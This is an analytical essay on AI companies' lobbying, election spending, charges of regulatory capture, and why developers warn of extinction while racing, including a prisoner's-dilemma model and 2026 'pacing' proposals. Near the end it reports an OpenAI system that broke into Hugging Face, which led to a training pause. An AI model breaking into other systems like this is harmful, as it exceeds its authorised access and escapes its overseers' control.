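California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue if a model caused a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a much milder law that mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, ended up close to SB 53 after she negotiated changes.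 Some members of Congress tried to block such laws in 2025 with a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

A dash in this table means the company left little public record of its own position. It may have relied on a trade association.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Overriding state laws, 2025 | EU code of practice, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU rules instead | Asked the White House for relief from state laws | Signed |
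| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then leaned in favour | Endorsed | Opposed the ten-year ban | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | – | Asked for federal law to override state laws | Signed, with complaints |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step once it was law | Lobbied for the ban | Refused |
| Microsoft | – | – | Lobbied for the ban | Signed |

OpenAI's requests to lawmakers changed substantially between 2023 and 2025. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the bill would drive engineers out of California and that such rules should come from the federal government. In March 2025 it proposed that companies cooperating voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state laws. A voluntary partnership is much weaker than a licence, so a preference for one national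 law over fifty state ones, even if sincere, does not fully explain the change.

Microsoft also proposed licences for highly capable models in May 2023. Two years later, the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year ban. This was less of a reversal for Meta, whose chief AI scientist, LeCun, had never shared the fears of extinction.

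Anthropic's positions fit its warnings better, though not perfectly. In July 2024 it asked California to drop the parts of SB 1047 that would have let the state act before any harm occurred. After the legislature accepted many of Anthropic's changes, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that he was not certain. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also criticised an early version of the RAISE Act as too broad. Both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the final version.

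In Europe, the companies' public and private positions were harder to compare until journalists obtained some of the documents. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had told European officials in 2022, while the EU was writing its AI Act, that its general-purpose models were not in themselves high-risk. Four of the five companies later signed the voluntary code of practice that helps developers show they comply with the Act. Signing is fairly weak evidence of support for strict rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a study of industry influence by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, gives the code as an example of rules that grew weaker at each stage of drafting, with industry taking part, until its human rights protections became optional. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Birhane and colleagues describe this as the Commission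 adopting industry's call to "simplify" the law before it had fully taken effect.

### Lobbyists

OpenAI spent $2.99 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and Anthropic spent $3.13 million, far less than the older technology companies. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) puts the total for 11 big technology companies at more than $105 million, though much of that lobbying was on subjects other than AI.

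*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) found that 3,570 lobbyists, or 26 percent of all those registered federally, reported working on AI in 2025. The study was written for Public Citizen, the campaign group that sued the AI developers in November 2026. Microsoft had 63 of these lobbyists, Meta 55 and Google 45. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the 31 largest clients. The 26 percent includes anyone who mentioned AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles in even one lobbying report, so it overstates how many people work mainly on AI policy.

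Not all of the groups that lobbied on AI wanted weaker rules. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. Some of that money came from copyright holders who want to restrict what developers can do. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did.

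Rival developers also lobby together when their interests align. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree over safety laws, but both belong to the Data Center Coalition, a trade association that lobbied the White House in 2025.

### The 2026 elections

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors.

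The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its priorities include opposing preemption unless Congress first sets a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's central nonprofit, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to an affiliated super PAC.

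Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the company's February gift as help for candidates, but in July Anthropic (2026) stated that neither of its gifts could be used to influence an election. The restriction probably matters less than it appears to, because a gift for public education can free a group to spend more of its unrestricted money on elections. Public First Action had plenty of other money to use this way, having raised more than $80 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

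OpenAI's link to Leading the Future is looser in one respect, because the Brockmans gave as individuals. The group's spending was still awkward for the company. Six months after OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the law.

Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million across all the primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore helped defeat the sponsor of a safety law, but the winner was not an opponent of such laws.

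By November, AI super PACs had spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. Their largest spending in a close general-election race was in South Carolina, where two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either super PAC network supported in close races also lost. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million left.

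Super PACs can make their results look better by supporting candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that the AI groups copied. Fairshake said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, or 56 percent. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats.

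These losses do not show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money, because Democrats won control of Congress in a very good year for the party and would probably have beaten many of the same Republicans anyway. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named the cost of living and government corruption. Hiscott and Hendrycks, who work with a group that favours regulation, still consider AI's effect on the results unclear. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks that AI decided few votes outside local races, but that the result makes strong AI legislation much more likely.

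Election spending can also influence lawmakers before anyone votes. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to sponsor a safety bill, and that effect wouldn't show up in a count of wins and losses. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency industry's influence came from politicians' fear of its money, and that losing so many close races has weakened that influence. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

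### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei asked Congress to require frontier developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their companies. He also proposed letting the government block a training run it considered too dangerous. He opposes a general pause, but would require a developer with a much stronger new model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

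These requests go well beyond anything in SB 53. Someone who believes Amodei's warnings would be much more likely to make such requests than to ask for voluntary standards.

David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that a regulator or a law comes to serve the industry it is meant to control. Sacks had made the same accusation in October 2025, when he said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that some members of Congress share the suspicion. It quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, who said a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors".

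This charge makes economic sense. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $30 million a year for testing, lawyers and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.3 percent of its revenue on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 30 percent. The small company might close and lose its customers to the large one. A rule can also favour one kind of product. A developer cannot shut down a model after releasing it for anyone to download, so a strict shutdown requirement would hurt companies that give models away, as Meta did, more than those that keep them on their own servers.

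*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies a more general version of the argument to technology law. Dickinson draws on the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few large companies gain a lot from a favourable rule, while each member of the public loses too little to fight it. Dickinson therefore prefers existing general law, such as negligence and fraud. Companies would then have less regulation to shape in their favour, but these laws mostly apply after someone has been hurt, which is a serious drawback if the harm could be catastrophic.

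Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small companies by exempting them. SB 53's heaviest duties, for example, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But a law can still burden some large companies more than others. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and has METR's evaluators in its offices, so a law requiring both would burden it less than it would a rival that does neither.

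The waiting period is harder to explain as an attack on competitors. If it applied only to models stronger than any already in use, it would mainly slow the leading company, which might well be Anthropic. If every company had to wait after each big improvement, the rule would do more to keep companies in their current positions. The effect on competition would depend on details that a short description doesn't include.

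The charge also fits poorly with the history of SB 1047. If strict rules reliably protected large developers, OpenAI, Google and Meta should have welcomed the bill, but all three opposed it. Anthropic asked California to weaken it. Sacks could reply that Anthropic hopes to gain an advantage over other large companies rather than over start-ups, and nothing in the public record rules this out.

### What would show capture

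A law that matches a company's wishes is not enough to show regulatory capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter on this point. A company may support a rule because the rule is good for the public, or for reasons unrelated to its rivals. The 1965 cigarette labelling law looks like capture because it blocked stronger warnings.

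Internal documents would be the best evidence, such as a memo that valued a safety rule by the number of competitors it would eliminate. Without one, the most useful test is whether a company supports rules that would burden it more than others. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is a weak test, because the law mostly requires things the company was already doing. Support for a government power to stop the company's own training runs is a better test, provided Anthropic still supports that power when Congress writes the details.

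Once enough AI developers have publicly traded shares, economists could run another test by studying an AI safety bill as Meng and Rode studied the Waxman-Markey climate bill. If Anthropic's shares rose and its rivals' fell whenever the bill became more likely to pass, investors would be expecting the bill to give Anthropic an advantage over its rivals. Investors could be wrong, and the bill could make people safer even if it helped Anthropic.

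Tran and colleagues looked for a different kind of capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests for views on AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. They conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies can capture the process through public comments alone. The finding covers only what companies submit in public, and a company that can get a private meeting has less need to cite evidence in its comment.

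### Studies of how AI companies influence policy

For an earlier study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues governments discuss, 13 described direct advocacy and 10 described influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules with the wrong priorities, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's complaint. Interviews with 17 people can show what kinds of influence experts notice, but not how common each kind is.

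Birhane and colleagues attempted a count in 2026. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of influence, ranging from lobbying and political donations to "hyping technologies" and "playing victim". Two researchers then read each of 100 news articles and recorded which mechanisms it described. They found 249 instances. Forty-nine of the articles also contained an argument that, in the researchers' view, served to justify capture:

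| Argument | Share of the 100 articles |
|---|---|
| Regulation stifles innovation | 16% |
| Regulation is red tape | 15% |
| Competitiveness matters more | 12% |
| Rules are unclear or inconsistent | 7% |

Appeals to the national interest, such as the danger of losing an "AI race", ranked third, between red tape and competitiveness.

The 249 instances are weak evidence of how much capture takes place, which Birhane and colleagues state they did not try to measure. They also say that their results cannot show whether any mechanism changed a law. The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Of the 100 articles, 75 were Reuters coverage of four big AI policy events, and 3 percent of those mentioned lobbying. The other 25 came from the researchers' own collection of articles about influence over regulation, and 40 percent of those mentioned lobbying. The University of Edinburgh's *Study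 maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* incorrectly describes all 100 as coverage of the four events.

The labels also required a lot of judgment. Before discussing their disagreements, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and none of the same mechanisms for 35. Some categories are very broad. A minister who says that regulation would slow growth may be repeating a company's message or may have reached that view independently, and a news story rarely shows which. Birhane and colleagues nevertheless conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. That conclusion needs evidence about effects, which their study was not designed to provide, though their list is a useful guide to where influence might occur.

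### Whether anyone pays for doubt about AI risk

Besides trying to influence laws, tobacco and oil companies paid to make the danger of their products look doubtful. In his 2018 paper *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, the risk researcher Seth Baum asked whether the same could happen with AI. He considered doubts that AI much smarter than people will ever exist, that it would be catastrophic, or that it deserves attention now. He thought these doubts were mostly honest at the time, but he expected companies to have a strong financial reason to promote them. He thought companies would probably succeed if they tried, because the subject is so uncertain and there were already many sincere sceptics to promote.

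The 2023 statement on extinction showed that the heads of the leading developers did not behave as Baum feared. His prediction fits some of their investors better. That year, Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of Britain's House of Lords that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of seeing how AI models reach their conclusions. Researchers working on that problem considered it far from solved. The firm had money at stake and gave lawmakers a much too reassuring account of the science. But calling this manufactured doubt would require evidence that the firm knew better, and there is none.

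The super PACs seem to avoid the subject. Moore found that early advertisements from Leading the Future's affiliates mostly did not mention AI. An advertisement about immigration or the cost of living may help to defeat a legislator who wrote a safety law, but it does not cast doubt on the dangers of AI. During the fight over SB 1047, some venture capitalists warned that the bill could send start-up founders to jail. The Brookings Institution called this a misrepresentation, though it concerned the bill rather than the technology.

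There is better evidence that companies have interfered with research on their existing products. *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics* (Jones and Sunderland, 2025) cites a Reuters report that Google's reviewers demanded changes to at least three AI papers to avoid showing its technology in a negative light. It also describes Meta employees who said managers had shut down research on harm to children. Jones and Sunderland work for Issue One, which campaigns for regulation, and most of their examples concern social media. If these accounts are accurate, the companies acted much as Philip Morris did when it kept its research on smoke to itself. The cases don't show anyone funding doubt about whether advanced AI could escape human control.

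Such funding is very hard to detect when the recipients sincerely hold their views. LeCun doubted that AI would threaten humanity long before any safety bill threatened Meta's business, so Meta's money probably doesn't explain his opinion. But an AI company could benefit by paying for a sceptic's conference, research post or publicity, much as the makers of heart drugs funded cardiologists who already agreed with them. The signs would be hidden payments, or private documents showing that the company took the risk more seriously than the sceptics it supported.

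The same questions apply to money on the other side. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for fellows working on technology policy in Washington, many of them in congressional offices. Jones and Sunderland present this as technology money buying influence. Sceptics of AI risk object to it because Open Philanthropy has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. The fellows may well believe everything they tell Congress, as LeCun does. Legislators who hear from either should know who is paying, and should ask which equally qualified people they aren't hearing from because nobody funded them.

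## Why AI developers warn of danger and keep building

Cigarette makers denied that smoking killed people, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic say that AI might kill everyone and keep building it. Many critics think the warnings are a strategy to advertise how powerful the product is, draw attention away from the harm AI already does, and encourage rules that large companies can easily meet. The developers mostly blame competition. They say that each would slow down if the others did, but that none can risk doing so alone.

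### The case for strategy

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decision-making, published a short version of the strategy argument in April 2026. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts cigarette makers, who responded to bad findings by asking for more research, with AI executives, who started talking about the end of civilisation when politicians began to worry about discrimination, false information and deepfakes. Kayser-Bril points out that even the nuclear power industry always played down the risk of a catastrophe.

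The evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them kept to it, and Musk started an AI company, xAI, that same year. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time. A 2021 European Commission document had not listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI, but in September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning that AI executives had signed in May. She then praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States.

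ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the 2021 document and the 2023 speech, and it could easily have alarmed executives and politicians independently. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment than the warnings critics credit for it, and that the investment then gave people more reason to worry.

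The AI Act also fits the strategy argument poorly. The version that negotiators agreed in December 2023 gave developers of the most capable general models duties that were not in the 2021 draft. If executives hoped that talk of future dangers would protect them from regulation, it partly backfired. Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the Act "a few months later", but the Commission did not formally propose postponing its high-risk rules until November 2025.

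Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this together, as cigarette makers did in 1953, and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess about the executives' motives.

The claim that warnings are advertising has some merit. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, which was alarming but also excellent advertising for the model. But according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the announcement helped push the Trump administration into controlling which models companies could release. Anthropic later had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. If Anthropic had foreseen these restrictions, it probably would not have chosen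 to advertise this way, but it may not have foreseen them.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, make a more careful argument about safety tools rather than talk of extinction. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described how companies can use technology to avoid a law and treated lobbying as the main way to change one. Yew and Judge argue that companies can also use technology to change laws. As an example of avoidance, they cite Google's response to the draft AI Act, which required that regulators have direct access to datasets. Google argued in 2021 that its privacy technology would make this hard for some datasets.

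Safety tests can help a company change a bill before it becomes law. Developers describe their tests as rigorous enough to detect when a model becomes dangerous, so voluntary promises based on them look sufficient. They also call the science of testing "nascent", which makes a detailed law look premature. OpenAI used the word in 2023 when it urged the US government to focus on improving the tests. Amodei used it in 2024 as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" in California.

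Developers benefit from both descriptions, but both can be partly true, because a test may work well for one danger and badly for another. Independent evaluators also call the science immature. Yew and Judge say they are not arguing that the tools are ineffective. Their examples show how a safety test can serve a company's political interests, but not that the company runs the test for that reason. Amodei has since asked for mandatory testing although the science is still young, which is some evidence against reading his 2024 letter as a pretext.

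### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The distraction claim is the easiest part of the strategy argument to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people and hypotheses registered in advance. One group read five headlines, with short summaries, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about the harm AI does today or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

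Participants then rated several dangers. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on their ratings of present harms, compared with the control group:

| Experiment | Participants | Can AI cause them? (1–5) | How serious would they be? (1–10) | How likely are they? (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000 US | +0.18 | – | – |
| May | 1,500 US, 1,500 UK | – | −0.42 | +0.36 |
| June | 4,800 US | +0.12 | +0.11 | +0.07 |

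If the headlines had distracted people, these numbers would be negative, but only one is. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so a few striking results would probably occur by chance. After they adjusted for this, the fall of 0.42 just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They asked the question again in the larger June experiment and found no fall. That experiment's margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

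The headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. But participants still considered present harms much more likely than extinction.

This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make ordinary people stop caring about present harms, but much weaker evidence about lawmakers. A survey participant can rate both dangers 8 out of 10, while a committee with time for one hearing has to choose between them. Lawmakers also hear from lobbyists for years, whereas the participants read five headlines in one afternoon. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, saying that the experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A better test would compare how much committee time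 and agency money went to present harms before and after the 2023 warnings.

The tobacco industry's research on stress worked differently, by offering another explanation for heart disease. The possibility that AI will wipe out humanity doesn't explain why a hiring program rejects women, so it can only distract people from the problem. *Examining Popular Arguments* accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract from present harms. But they could do that without mentioning extinction.

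### A race between two companies

Axios and others compare the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to wait for better safety measures or race ahead. Each cell gives the value of the result to A, then to B:

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

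If B waits, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by waiting. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both waited. Promising to wait doesn't solve the problem, because each company would gain by breaking its promise.

An enforced rule can solve this problem. If the government imposes a penalty worth 2 on any company that races, racing alone brings 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from waiting. If the rival also races, racing brings 1 − 2 = −1, less than the 0 from waiting. Each company now does better by waiting whatever the other does, so a company could sensibly ask for a rule that would penalize it for racing.

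The rule also needs inspectors. If they catch only 40 percent of the companies that race, a penalty of 2 averages out to 0.8. A company that races alone then gets 3.2, so both companies go back to racing. At that penalty, inspectors have to catch more than half. This is one reason evaluators inside the companies matter so much to any agreement.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reaches a related result for two companies that aren't rivals, one that builds a general model and one that adapts it for a particular use. Suitable safety standards for both can make the product safer and better than it would be with no regulation. Weak standards that apply only to the company that adapts the model can make the product less safe.

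A rule also fails if it doesn't cover an important competitor. American companies and officials fear that China would take the lead if they slowed down. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, warns that governments use this fear to justify removing safeguards altogether. So people can cite competition to argue for a shared rule or for no rule, and a company that simply dislikes regulation can cite it too.

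The example also assumes that both companies gain slightly if they both race. If A thought such a race would probably destroy the world, it would assign that outcome a value far below zero, such as −5. If B raced, A would do better to wait and get 0, as long as dropping out made disaster less likely. A developer that fears extinction and keeps building must therefore think either that the chance is fairly small or that leaving the race would not reduce it.

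Cigarette makers were in a very different position from AI developers, because bad news about smoking threatened a market the cigarette companies shared. From 1953 they defended that market together. Their cooperation hurt the public, whereas an agreement among AI developers to slow down might help it.

Such an agreement could still be illegal, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that began the September calls for a slowdown, Amodei (2026) says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The tobacco companies' joint research committee is a good reason for a government rather than the industry to write the terms.

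Competition is at best a partial explanation of why OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Developers driven only by competition should have welcomed binding rules that also covered their rivals. Yet the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, says large parts of the industry fought even this narrow bill "with all their might". The three companies could reply that a state law does little about Chinese competitors, but it would have bound their main American ones.

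### What the warnings cost

A warning is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would be unlikely to give it. Suppose 90 percent of worried companies would sign an open letter, and so would 80 percent of companies that only want to look worried. By Bayes' rule, a signature multiplies the odds that a company is worried by 90 ÷ 80, or about 1.1. If 30 percent of worried companies would make an expensive sacrifice, but only 3 percent of the others would, the sacrifice multiplies the odds by 10.

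Staff at frontier AI developers published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and later reached 1,386. Signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Pacing the Frontier* says that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than people can understand or control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" such work.

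The AI workers who signed the open letter did not ask any company to slow down now. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause." Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement from the company supporting the idea. Signing a letter that your employer helped write is much safer than publishing your employer's secrets, as a Philip Morris chemist would have had to do in 1961.

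The letter may still be useful. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. In the two-company example, A still gains nothing by waiting, even if it knows that B would also prefer a truce. But if each knows that the other would prefer a truce, they have a good reason to ask for a rule together.

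Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the OpenAI system that broke into Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed slowing down, without halting training, to give companies time to make their models safe and outsiders time to check. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had then.

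Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had disagreed two days earlier. Nvidia sells chips to most of the competitors, so it profits from the race whoever wins.

Agreeing committed these leaders to very little, because most of what Amodei proposed depended on other companies or governments acting too. Both a sincere company caught in a prisoner's dilemma and a company that expected the talks to fail would offer to slow down on those terms. Anthropic went further by committing to admit outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did.

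Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei means what he says but that his concern "takes a back seat" to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a $30 trillion market, and Karpf writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The share sale is a fair test of Amodei's priorities because it helps pay for the next model, but it isn't decisive, since selling shares doesn't itself train one. Karpf also says that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that Amodei would revise them if they got in the company's way.

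OpenAI made a more expensive decision in July, when it paused its own model training. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the pause, and OpenAI shut down and encrypted the unreleased model involved. But a company whose system has broken into another firm has strong legal reasons to stop, whatever it thinks about extinction. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the "critical" level at which OpenAI has pledged to halt development until it has better controls. OpenAI had not said whether it agreed. A pledge like this is weak evidence if the company that made it also decides when it applies.

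Anthropic had no such incident to explain its delay. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that the company needed time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

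Anthropic's pause in one training run probably delayed dangerous capabilities very little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). The median estimate was a delay of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the pause.

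Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before it uses a leading new model to improve later ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of such waits on the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people:

| Step | AI Futures Project's estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
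| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days | – |
| 14-day wait after every new model | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all office work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) or 60–90-day wait (AI Futures Project) | 2 months for AI research, 3.5–5 months for nearly all office work | 126 days |

The two sets of estimates are not independent, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and both are forecasts about a kind of AI that nobody has built. But even the longest delay in the table is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström, who thinks development should stop, wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the inadequacy of the 14-day offer left him almost speechless.

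A sincere company can make a real sacrifice that achieves very little. The two or three days measure only how much the delay slows AI down, not what Anthropic gave up or how much safer the next model will be after six more weeks of security work.

Investors did not seem to think the sacrifice was large. Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's prices are weak evidence, and the same essay proposed laws that investors may have expected to favour Anthropic. Still, the delay was a stronger signal than the letter or the September calls, because Anthropic acted without waiting for its rivals. The delay is also slight evidence against Karpf's prediction that Amodei would drop his proposals when they became inconvenient.

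### The case for staying at the front

Developers also give a reason for building that doesn't depend on being forced to race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger depends on who builds AI and how, so a careful company can reduce it by taking part. Other companies can copy the safety methods it publishes, and they have to compete with it for staff. Amodei says that when recruits join because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

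He adds that a company has more influence when it leads, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If a careful company left, the main effect would be that a less careful one took its place. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic making this point about a pause by a single company: "It would change who the front-runner is".

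There is some evidence that rivals copy good practices. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 linking stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar ones. In 2026 OpenAI followed Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators, though it gave them less access. But these policies are among the voluntary commitments that Yew and Judge say can head off binding law. The spread of a safety practice can therefore support both Amodei's account and theirs.

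Critics reply that rivals also copy Anthropic's speed. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's race for the lead pushes other companies to race harder, while even Anthropic's best safety practices remain "woefully inadequate". He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei admits. This last point seems to me the best objection, because it accepts most of Amodei's argument and still gives Anthropic a reason to slow down.

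The industry's history also supports the critics. OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that the world needed a leading laboratory that put the public interest first. Some of its staff left, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever later left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence. Each new company may have been more careful than the last, but each also added a competitor.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project want a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed, they would want research to resume as slowly as possible without the United States losing to China. They think making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China would last. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Much of this disagreement is about how long it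 will take to learn to control very capable AI, which nobody knows.

### Both explanations at once

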